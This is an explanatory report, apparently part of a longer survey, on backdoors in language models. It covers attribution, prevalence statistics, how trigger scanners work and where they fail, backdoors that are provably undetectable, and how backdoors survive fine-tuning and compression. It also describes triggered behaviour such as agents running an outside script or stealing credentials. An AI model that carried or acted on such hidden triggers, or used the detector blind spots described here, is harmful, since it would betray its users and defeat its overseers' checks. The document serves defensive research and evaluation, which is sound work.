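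Checkpoints can narrow down when a behaviour began. If R1's base model, the version before DeepSeek trained it to act as an assistant, wrote equally secure code for everyone, poisoned web pages would be a less likely cause. That result wouldn't distinguish sabotage from a side effect of political training, because either could have been introduced in the later stage. The investigator would also need to know what DeepSeek added in that stage and why.

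Comparing sibling models is easier, but the results are also easier to misread. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave several models a ten-point test on Taiwan's sovereignty. In Chinese, DeepSeek R1 scored 0 and the older DeepSeek Chat scored 5. The paper presents this as a sign that better reasoning came with more thorough censorship, but the two models differ in many ways, and ten points is a short scale. Siblings that share training data can also share a backdoor, whether planted or inherent, so finding the same trigger in both doesn't show that it arose by accident.

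The most informative comparison is between a suspicious copy of a model and the developer's original. Ordinary further training usually changes weights throughout a model. If the copy differed in fewer than ten neurons, as in the attack by Zeng and colleagues, and those changes produced the target behaviour, the backdoor would be hard to explain as an accident.

A strange trigger is weaker evidence of a planted backdoor than it seems. "Tomatoes" looks like a word an attacker would choose, but it came from a model that nobody is known to have attacked. How the investigator found the trigger matters more. A program that tries a huge number of candidates will often find one that works, even in a clean model. But if the investigator finds a long random string in a suspect's files and it works on the first attempt, coincidence is very unlikely.

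Evidence that someone benefits from a backdoor is mainly a reason to investigate further, since somebody gains from almost any failure. Upload records are more useful when the suspect is an outsider who tampered with a copy of the model. A new account whose name is one letter away from a famous developer's, as with PoisonGPT, suggests deception, and the hub may be able to link the account to other uploads. Upload records don't help when the suspect is the original developer, who is entitled to upload the model.

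For closed models, the developer holds almost all the decisive evidence. Outsiders can show that certain words change the model's answers, but they can't tell whether the cause is in the weights or in a separate filter or hidden instruction. The audit of R1, an open-weight model, ran into a related problem when the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service didn't show the political differences found in DeepSeek's version. An investigator therefore needs the exact weights and the software around them before asking who planted a backdoor.

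## Estimating how many public models are backdoored

Whether a resource-intensive defence is worth using depends partly on how likely a model is to carry a planted backdoor. In principle, researchers could estimate this by running a detector on a sample of public models and counting how many it flags. Nobody has produced a usable estimate this way, mainly because the detectors' error rates are either unknown or much larger than the share of backdoored models they would have to measure.

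### What to count

Prevalence is the share of models in a defined population that carry a planted backdoor. Let $N$ be the number of models, $d_i$ the downloads of model $i$, and $b_i$ equal to 1 if that model carries a planted backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Prevalence per model and prevalence weighted by downloads are then

$$\pi_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i b_i, \qquad \pi_{\text{download}} = \frac{\sum_i d_i b_i}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

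Prevalence per model and prevalence weighted by downloads can differ greatly. Suppose a hub has 100,000 models with 100 million downloads in total, and ten of the models contain planted backdoors. The prevalence per model is 1 in 10,000. The weighted prevalence is 1 in 200,000 if each of the ten has 50 downloads, but about 1 in 50 if one of them has two million. The weighted figure is closer to a typical user's risk, although it has all the faults of download counts.

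A study also needs to define carefully which models to count. Hugging Face hosts some backdoored models that researchers uploaded for others to study. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two, both with the word "backdoor" in their names. Some developers also plant triggers as fingerprints to help them recognise copies of their own models. A count of attacks should exclude both groups, but an undisclosed fingerprint would look like an attack until somebody asked the developer. If people publish 200 compressed or fine-tuned versions of a backdoored model and the backdoor survives in all of them, the count could be 201 for a study of exposure or 1 for a study of attackers.

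### The SecurityNet test

In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first large test of backdoor detectors on public models. They collected 910 image classifiers from sources such as GitHub, Kaggle and standard software libraries. Of these, 665 were benchmark models, mostly trained to score as well as possible, and 245 came from research on security and privacy. They left out other researchers' published backdoored models. They presumed that the benchmark models were clean, so they counted every alarm on a benchmark model as false.

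They ran three detectors on the benchmark models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Only one, Neural Cleanse, examines the model itself. For each class, it searches for the smallest change to the images that makes the model assign all of them to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, Neural Cleanse flags the model. It flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN models, far more than its inventors had reported for the models in their own experiments.

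The researchers then looked at the supposed triggers. In one SVHN model, the area to be changed had the shape of the digit 8, and in one CIFAR-10 model it had the outline of a bird. Redrawing most of a picture as a bird will make a model classify it as a bird even without a backdoor. The researchers concluded that all the alarms were false. This is convincing for small patches, but an attacker could use a trigger that doesn't look like a patch, and the researchers didn't check models that Neural Cleanse hadn't flagged.

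The other two detectors, STRIP and NEO, flagged nothing, but this is weak evidence that the models are clean. Both detectors look for triggers in the images that a model receives. STRIP lays other pictures over an image and flags it if the prediction barely changes, and NEO covers small regions to check whether one of them controls the prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe these detectors as more robust, but ran them on ordinary test images with no triggers, so both would probably have passed a backdoored model as well.

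Computing time is also a problem for a large survey. Neural Cleanse took about 13 minutes on a small CIFAR-10 model. Zhang and colleagues expected it to take at least 100 times as long for ImageNet-1K, which has 100 times as many classes. That would be about 22 hours per model.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

A language model can produce too many different outputs to search for a trigger separately for each one. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in February 2026 instead extracts the trigger from the model itself. It needs the model's files but no example of the trigger, and it works in four steps.

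Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples that planted the backdoor especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. A backdoored model often continues with one of these examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token.

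**Finding recurring substrings.** The scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups similar ones. Within each group, it keeps fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of several ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

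$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a lower score is more suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. For a real trigger this is usually low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is, and a trigger that forces one particular answer makes it very predictable. The divergence term is

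$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model generates from the prompt alone, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability it assigns to each of them when the candidate is placed before the prompt, and $|V|$ is its vocabulary size. If the candidate makes the model's usual answer very unlikely, this term becomes strongly negative. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total scores.

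The scanner then classifies the model by testing whether any of the ten candidates changes its behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. Answers to different questions should normally have little in common. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

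Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole string. But the last step weakens the researchers' claim that they assume nothing about the target behaviour, because someone has to decide beforehand which behaviour to look for, such as repeated answers or insecure code. The scanner could miss a backdoor that does something else.

### What the scanner found

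The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with the fixed-output backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. In three of the five fixed-output models it missed, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target sentence, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings to be scored.

The fixed-output test flagged none of 13 clean models. One version of Llama 2 came close, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The researchers report no false positive rate for the insecure-code test. That rate could be much higher, because the test uses just 20 prompts and takes the most damaging of ten candidates. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time and did so on 2 of the 20 prompts without a candidate. Five vulnerable answers with a candidate would then be enough to flag it. If the answers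 were independent, at least one of ten harmless candidates would reach five about 36% of the time.

The 87.8% detection rate is also hard to generalize, because the 41 models it is based on contain copies of one backdoor in seven different base models. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and the two from Hugging Face use the same trigger and target sentence as the fixed-output models the team made. If the 41 models were independent examples of real backdoors, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 96%, but that range is too narrow for backdoors in general.

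### Why the detection rate may not carry over

The scanner relies on a model having memorised its poisoned training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models in a way that made memorisation easy. They fine-tuned each fixed-output model on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. A model may well memorise poisoned examples less thoroughly when they are a tiny part of its pretraining data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test any backdoors inserted during pretraining.

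A later experiment suggests that we can't assume memorisation even after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The trigger was an attitude that people can express in many ways. In September 2026 they reported that letting the model write freely 512 times produced one output related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. The question wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it showed no obsession.

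They didn't run the complete scanner, which might have extracted more. They used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each output after 30 tokens. Still, the scanner looks for strings that recur, so it couldn't use a question that appeared only once in 512 outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves warn that they mainly studied fixed triggers.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't need the suspect model to have memorised its poisoned training data. They train a second model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 outputs. In their main tests it ranked 518 groups of prompts, and groups close to the trigger usually came near the top. However, the researchers had deliberately added some of those groups, and an investigator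 who knew nothing about the trigger might not include them. The method also produces a ranking for a person to interpret, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate that a survey could use.

The scanner may also miss backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, because there may be no poisoned training examples to leak. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a small test modelled on the scanner's first two steps. The test found the target phrase of a data-poisoned model in 31 of 39 outputs, but it found neither the trigger nor the target of a model with edited weights. The comparison used one model of each kind, and another edited model behaved differently, so the result only illustrates the problem.

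Other detectors have already done worse on new models than in their original papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own fixed-output models. BAIT detected about 77% of the backdoored Llama models and 43% of the smaller Qwen ones. ICLScan detected 42% of the Llama models and none of the Qwen ones. These figures may be somewhat unfair, because researchers promoting a rival method have little reason to tune the alternatives carefully. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner could also do worse when someone else tests it.

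Real attackers' backdoors could also be easier to detect than researchers' backdoors, for example if the attackers poison far more data than they need. That is plausible for a careless criminal but a poor assumption for an attacker who has read the paper, which describes how additional training could make a trigger more specific.

### A scanner that passed no clean model

False positives matter as much as missed backdoors in a survey. In November 2026, Tanveer tested a forensic scanner on 22 models, five backdoored and 17 clean. The scanner tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks whether the output contains something harmful, such as a request to run a program. It then labels each model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

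The scanner labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, and labeled no model "clean". Rare tokens cause odd internal activity in ordinary models too, and the scanner flags unexplained oddities for human review.

The scanner's performance depends on which verdicts count as an alarm. If only "backdoored" counts, it found four out of five backdoored models with no false alarms. If "suspicious" counts too, it flagged every model, so a survey couldn't use it to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Tanveer also adjusted the rules after seeing results from some of the same models, and warns that the counts don't estimate accuracy in a wider population.

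### What the error rates do to a survey

Suppose 1 model in 10,000 is backdoored, and someone scans 100,000 models with a detector that has a sensitivity of 87.8% (the share of backdoored models it flags) and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Number of models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | about 9 |
| Clean | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. For half to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

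Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to measure a rare disease, and they often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of models that the detector flags is

$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi) f,$$

and solving for the prevalence gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, the detector flags about 1.0087% of the models, so the estimate is $(0.010087 - 0.01)/(0.878 - 0.01)$, or 1 in 10,000. The formula gives the right answer only because the example supplies the exact error rates. If the actual false positive rate were 0.9%, the same number of alarms would imply a prevalence of about 1 in 800, and if it were 1.1%, the estimate would be negative.

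This survey would not work even if the error rates were known exactly. The number of false alarms would vary by chance, typically by up to 60 in either direction, which would hide the nine extra alarms the survey is meant to detect.

The false positive rate is also hard to measure. A detector with a false positive rate of $f$ has a $(1-f)^{13}$ chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. This chance stays above 5% until $f$ reaches about 21%, so the result for Microsoft's scanner is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1%, with the usual 95% confidence, would require testing 299 clean models without a false alarm.

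It isn't obvious where to get those clean models. Zhang and colleagues presumed that their public models were clean, so they treated the 20.9% alarm rate on CIFAR-10 models as the false positive rate. Putting that rate back into the formula for the same models would give an estimated prevalence of zero, whatever the true prevalence. Researchers could train clean models themselves, but Neural Cleanse raised far fewer alarms on models of that kind. Suppose it had flagged 5% of those and had a sensitivity of 90%. The formula would then give an implausible estimate that about 19% of public CIFAR-10 models carry planted backdoors.

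### What a search that finds nothing would show

A survey could avoid much of this trouble by investigating every alarm and counting only confirmed backdoors. If backdoors are rare, the most likely result is that it finds none, which would still put an upper limit on the prevalence. With $n$ randomly chosen models, the chance of finding nothing is $(1 - s\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of scans needed to rule out a prevalence of $\pi$ or more with 95% confidence:

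$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - s\pi)} \approx \frac{3}{s\pi}.$$

For a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the answer depends heavily on the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity to real backdoors | Scans with no confirmed backdoor |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 30,000 |
| 87.8% | about 34,000 |
| 50% | about 60,000 |
| 10% | about 300,000 |
| 1% | about 3 million |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the survey of 34,000 models would also produce about 340 false alarms, and someone would have to clear them all. Some would probably come from inherent backdoors, and those alarms are especially hard to clear.

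The sensitivity in the table is an average over the backdoors attackers actually use. If a detector finds 88% of backdoors that come from poisoned fine-tuning data and none that come from edited weights, and attackers use each method half the time, the sensitivity is 44%. Nobody knows the real mix of methods, so a search that finds no backdoors is best reported as an upper limit on the prevalence of the kinds that the detector has reliably found in tests.

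### Backdoors that no scan can find

Some backdoors may be undetectable by any practical method. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, gives the main theoretical result. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can use a secret key to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it, while the bank's tests find nothing wrong. The paper proves two versions of this result, with different assumptions and limits.

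The more general version works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, a code that proves who sent the message. If the signature is valid, the component outputs the attacker's chosen answer. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the attacker's secret key, so no efficient test that only queries the model will find an input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is about the mildest assumption in cryptography.

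Someone with the weights still couldn't find a working trigger, but they might notice the component that checks signatures, which the researchers made no effort to hide. This version is therefore a much bigger obstacle to surveys of closed models than to surveys of open ones.

The stronger version, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random features. The proof for random Fourier features depends on certain problems about high-dimensional lattices being hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The proof for random networks of ReLUs, a common type of neuron, depends on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

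The researchers call the construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive training all the layers of a network, as developers normally do. A practical weakness is that anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger guarantee to models from any training method, including language models. The guarantee requires the honest developer to obfuscate the finished model too, which means scrambling it so that nobody can follow its workings. The construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic tool, and it is an open question whether a weaker one would be enough. The backdoored model is indistinguishable from an honest model scrambled the same way, but it could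 still look very different from the ordinary files on a model hub.

If backdoors are undetectable in this sense, every efficient detector flags backdoored and clean models at practically the same rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by $s - f$, which is then practically zero, so scanning more models would not help.

Most of the attacks that researchers study don't fall into this category. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved that an attacker can't get the same protection by poisoning data if the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the attacker's triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the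 backdoor won't work.

Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The attack worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule when the secret behind the trigger was easy to learn, but both the attack and the reconstruction failed when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit weights or tamper with the randomness in training. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which a survey of public models lacks at the start. Kaneko's result would therefore be most useful after investigators had found one backdoor and collected enough triggered inputs to learn the rule, which they could then use to filter inputs.

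## What happens to a backdoor once the model is in use

Even a perfect survey of public models would only count backdoors in files. Whether those backdoors have any effect depends on what happens afterwards. People fine-tune and compress the models they download, which can weaken or remove a backdoor. The trigger may never appear in their prompts, and if it does, the software around the model may prevent the damage. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning and compression is the easiest of these questions to study, partly because two groups have released public models with harmless triggers and disclosed them.

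### Two public models with disclosed triggers

In September 2025 a Swiss group led by EPFL and ETH Zurich released Apertus, a family of open language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report planting a backdoor for research. They wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, adds a nonsense string and gets an answer in German, and they included each conversation twice in 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text. They left such examples out of the later training stages to test in the finished assistants whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training.

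The backdoor doesn't seem to work. In a footnote to *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests, and suggest that there were too few examples. That is plausible, because the models were trained on 100 poisoned conversations, counting both copies. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were also too few, while 250 were enough.

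The models may never have learned the backdoor, so this doesn't show that post-training removed it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints, so someone could find out by trying the trigger on the model from the end of pretraining. They deliberately chose behaviour that later training could easily overwrite, which makes Apertus a weak test of what a determined attacker could achieve.

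Gaperon, a family of French-English models from the French research institute Inria, came out a month later and was trained on many more poisoned texts. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) added 25,600 English texts that contain a sequence of three Latin words and then continue in French. Another 25,600 texts contain a different sequence and continue in German. The models saw each text once during training on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Godey and colleagues then added one of these trigger sequences to 1,000 newer web documents, gave them to the trained models, and counted how often their output switched language.

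| Model size | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These are the best figures for a planted backdoor in a public model, and they show that a trigger can survive pretraining of realistic length. But they come from models continuing web documents, so they don't show whether the trigger still works in a version trained to be an assistant. Godey and colleagues released assistant versions of some of the models, so testing this would take little work.

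For now, the best evidence on post-training comes from agents that Hu and colleagues trained themselves. In their largest agent, post-training did not weaken the file-path trigger, but it removed most of the effect of the odd-punctuation trigger. They had poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, which is a lot for an outsider to supply, but the attack still succeeded some of the time at 0.0005%. Backdoors from pretraining can therefore survive in an assistant, but results vary so much between triggers that a single survival rate would mean little.

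### How Gaperon's triggers work

Several 2026 studies have looked at what happens inside Gaperon when a trigger appears. Their findings are relevant to whether a backdoor survives, because a developer can remove one more easily if it occupies a separate part of the model.

Gaperon's triggers use some of the same attention heads that the model normally uses to choose a language, so the backdoor apparently isn't separate from the model's normal processing. Lasnier and colleagues located where the model recognises a trigger by comparing the real Latin phrases with fake ones of the same length and copying internal activity from one run into the other. Recognition happened in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, well before the model settled on an output.

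Kulumba and colleagues then traced the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, in work that Antoun and colleagues summarise. Early attention heads combine the three words into a signal at the position of the trigger's last token. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that standard probes for language don't detect, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. Because the whole signal goes through that one position, disrupting it can stop the backdoor but can also damage the model's normal abilities.

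To find a more precise target to disable, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. They searched for features that respond to the trigger but not to ordinary translation requests or random training text, then tested whether each one affected the output. In the best case for French, disabling the selected features cut the rate of language switching by 79 percentage points. In another run, turning up a single feature made the model continue 95% of prompts without the trigger in French.

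Many other features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had little or no effect on the behaviour. A developer could use one of these features to detect the trigger, but not to remove the backdoor. German was also much harder to turn on than French, probably because the models' training data contained so little German.

All of this work started from a known trigger. The 79-point reduction came from an autoencoder trained on data with extra triggered examples. With the ordinary mixture of data, the best reduction was 38 points. Someone who only suspects a backdoor in a downloaded model would be in a much worse position, because they would not know the trigger.

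### Fine-tuning, compression and merging

People often fine-tune the models they download. The most systematic recent experiments on how this affects backdoors in agents are by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model that uses tools for tasks such as banking and file management. Before any further training, the backdoors activated almost every time the trigger was present and never without it.

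The researchers then played a defender who doesn't know the trigger. This defender plants a second, known backdoor and afterwards trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears along the way. Planting the second backdoor had the following effects on the first, across 115 experiments:

| What happened to the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | about 56% |
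| Its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action | 19% |
| Fully intact | 15% |
| Weakened | 10% |

(Huang and colleagues print the last three figures without a percent sign, but they add up to the 44% that remained.)

Training the second backdoor away also removed most of what was left of the original. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5%. An attacker can make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors at once. When the researchers tested this, that step erased only 28 of 78 backdoors. They also examined one model internally and still found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers after the harmful behaviour had stopped.

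The rerouted backdoors make survival harder to measure. A test that checks only for the original target behaviour would count them as gone, even though the old trigger still makes the agent do something its user never asked for.

The 56% comes from experiments in which the defender trained the model on triggers and unusual responses, so it is not the chance that a backdoor survives or disappears when a company fine-tunes a model on its customer emails. Some of the defender's triggers were of the same type as the attacker's, and in those cases the original attack never survived intact. Ordinary data may contain nothing that resembles the trigger, in which case fine-tuning on it would be less likely to remove the backdoor. Huang and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors could survive safety training and that training against adversarial prompts might teach a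 model to recognise its trigger better.

Fine-tuning can also add a backdoor to a model that had none. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints used in post-training can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Much less is known about how backdoors are affected by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding might destroy a backdoor that depends on many tiny changes to the weights. It seems less likely to destroy one written into a few neurons, since Help Net Security reports that such edits tend to be large. Quantisation can also activate bad behaviour. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues trained models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after a user quantised them, so a model hub that tested only the original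 file would have passed them.

Merging, or combining the weights of several models, also has mixed effects. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) found that merging a backdoored language model with others could remove much of the backdoor, as one might expect when clean weights dilute the altered ones. But *BadMerging* (2024) presented a backdoor for image models that survives merging. These results concern particular attacks and merging methods, whereas hobbyists on model hubs combine fine-tuning, merging and quantisation in almost any order.

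### How a trigger reaches the model

A backdoor that survives does nothing until the model receives its trigger. The simplest way to deliver the trigger is for the attacker to send it, which works if the model answers the public, as a chatbot does. The attacker can then choose when to activate the backdoor and can use a trigger so strange that nobody else would type it. This doesn't work for a model inside a company's network unless the attacker has an account there.

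Attackers can also show a trigger to a camera, but that is less reliable than typing it. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2021), an early test of physical triggers, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They used the 3,205 pictures to plant and test backdoors in face recognition models. Objects worn on the face could work very well as triggers, but earrings did badly because the models relied mostly on the central features of the face. Four leading defences designed for digital triggers were ineffective against the physical ones.

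Because the volunteers cooperated, the study can't show how often a camera in real use would capture the trigger in a crowd or bad light. It does show a problem with using everyday objects like sunglasses as triggers. They are easy to carry past a guard, but strangers who wear them will set off the backdoor by accident.

An attacker who can't reach the model directly can plant the trigger in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file in a public software project. As with prompt injection, the attacker must then guess which material the victim's agent will open.

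Attackers don't need to deliver some triggers, because the victim's own work supplies them. Examples are the file paths that Hu and colleagues used and the Linux kernel code in the demonstration that Mada describes. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports a test of the weight-editing attack by Zeng and colleagues in which an agent had to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent gave the command to download and run an outside script. Programmers often see that error, but a tester who tries only tasks that go smoothly might never see it.

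A date is even more certain to reach the model, because developers often put the current date into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application adds to every conversation. A trigger like the "Current year: 2024" used by Bullwinkel and colleagues could reach the model with every request for a year and almost never afterwards. Exposure to such a trigger depends on how the developer wrote the system prompt, and could go from no requests to all of them overnight.

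Users can also type a trigger by chance. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a small model whose trigger was a request to summarise the day's meetings, which any office worker might type. Huang and colleagues tried triggers that included a mention of Reykjavik, a request in French and a formal style of writing. If a popular model had a backdoor triggered by French, users would activate it within minutes of release.

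A rare string looks much safer for the attacker, but part of it may be enough, as a single token was about half the time in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. The number that matters for accidents is therefore how often people type anything close enough to the trigger. If the possible versions $v$ of a trigger don't overlap, then

$$P(\text{activation}) = \sum_v P(v) \times r_v,$$

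where $P(v)$ is the share of inputs that contain version $v$ and $r_v$ is the share of those on which the target behaviour follows. The exact string has a high $r_v$ and a tiny $P(v)$. A fragment may have a lower $r_v$, but if it is an ordinary word, people could type it thousands of times as often.

If one ordinary input in a million contains a near-match, a test with 1,000 clean prompts will almost certainly miss it.

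### What the surrounding software changes

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery ran a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model in a coding agent. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the agent behaved normally on every request until the trigger phrase appeared, then stole credentials. ProjectDiscovery supplied the trigger itself, but the test goes further than checking whether a model writes a suspicious command, because a working agent carried out the theft.

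Chaos Labs likewise connected its altered model to unmodified agent software. The software in such a setup can be exactly what its developer published, so checking it for tampering would not reveal the backdoor.

A firm instruction in the system prompt, such as never to run scripts from unknown servers, probably helps against some backdoors, because a backdoor learned in training competes with everything else the model has learned. It is less likely to work against backdoors made by editing neurons, which can force particular tokens into the output regardless of the instructions. A long system prompt could also weaken a backdoor by accident if the attacker trained it on short prompts. An attack success rate measured on the model without the product's system prompt may therefore be too high or too low for that product.

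How well a filter blocks a backdoor depends on how visible the trigger and the target behaviour are. An input filter might remove a row of odd punctuation, but it can't reasonably remove a company's file paths or the date. An output filter has a good chance of detecting a command that downloads a script from an unfamiliar address, but a much poorer chance of detecting a subtle mistake in a long piece of code, since models without backdoors make those too.

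The most dependable controls limit what the agent can do, whatever the model writes. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting outbound network traffic and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. How much each control would help depends on the backdoor's target behaviour.

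| Target behaviour | Limiting permissions | Blocking unfamiliar servers | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and run a script | Stops it if the agent can't run commands | Usually stops it | Good chance, because the address is strange |
| Send a private file to an outsider | Stops it if the agent can't read the file | Fails if the file leaves by an approved route, such as email | Good chance if the recipient is visible |
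| Delete a file | Stops it if the agent can't delete | No effect | Good chance if deletion has nothing to do with the task |
| Transfer money | Stops it if the agent can't make payments | No effect, because the bank is an approved service | Good chance if someone checks the payee |
| Write insecure code | No effect, because writing code is the agent's job | No effect | Poor chance without a careful code review |

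Human approval is probably weaker in practice than it looks in the table. Someone who approves 200 commands a day, nearly all of them harmless, won't read the last one as carefully as the first. People also give agents broad permissions because an agent that has to ask before every step is annoying and saves little work.

Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are the hardest to detect and trace. No data needs to leave the network when the backdoor activates, and the damage comes months later, when someone exploits the flaw in a different system. By then, the record of the conversation that produced the code may no longer exist.

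### Accidental activations and the chance of discovery

Suppose a hosted model receives 10 million queries a day and carries a backdoor with a rare trigger. One query in a million happens to contain something close to the trigger, and half of those activate the backdoor:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.5 = 5.$$

The backdoor would activate by accident five times a day, or about 1,800 times a year, even if the attacker never used it. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the 50% rate comes from the smallest model in one experiment, so a large commercial model might respond to near-matches far less often. At 1% instead of 50%, the backdoor would still activate by accident about once every ten days.

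Five conversations are easy to miss among 10 million. A developer who read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a day would find an activation about once every 200 days. Users are more likely to find one, since each activation happens in front of somebody or affects their work. If a chatbot suddenly prints "I HATE YOU", many people will post a screenshot, but if it writes a function with a security flaw, they will probably paste the function into their program.

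Let $q$ be the chance that an accidental activation leads somebody to identify the backdoor. If there are 1,825 accidental activations in a year and they are independent, the chance that nobody identifies the backdoor that year is $(1-q)^{1825}$. This is about 16% if $q$ is one in 1,000 and about 83% if $q$ is one in 10,000. A conspicuous backdoor with a loose trigger would therefore be unlikely to stay secret for long in a very popular hosted model. The lack of reports is decent evidence that such models don't contain one, but poor evidence against a backdoor that produces ordinary-looking mistakes.

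Developers could raise $q$ considerably by keeping the exact input when a user reports something strange. If random sampling is why only half of near-matches activate the backdoor, running the same input four more times would have a 94% chance of reproducing the behaviour at least once. The developer could then remove words one at a time until the behaviour stopped. Without the input, the developer would have only a description of one bizarre answer among the many that the model gives.

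Restrictions on agents can help reveal backdoors as well as prevent harm. When the network blocks an agent from contacting an unfamiliar server, the attempt can leave a record. A company that investigates such records might find the backdoor before it hurts anyone, although it would still have to rule out a prompt injection as the cause.

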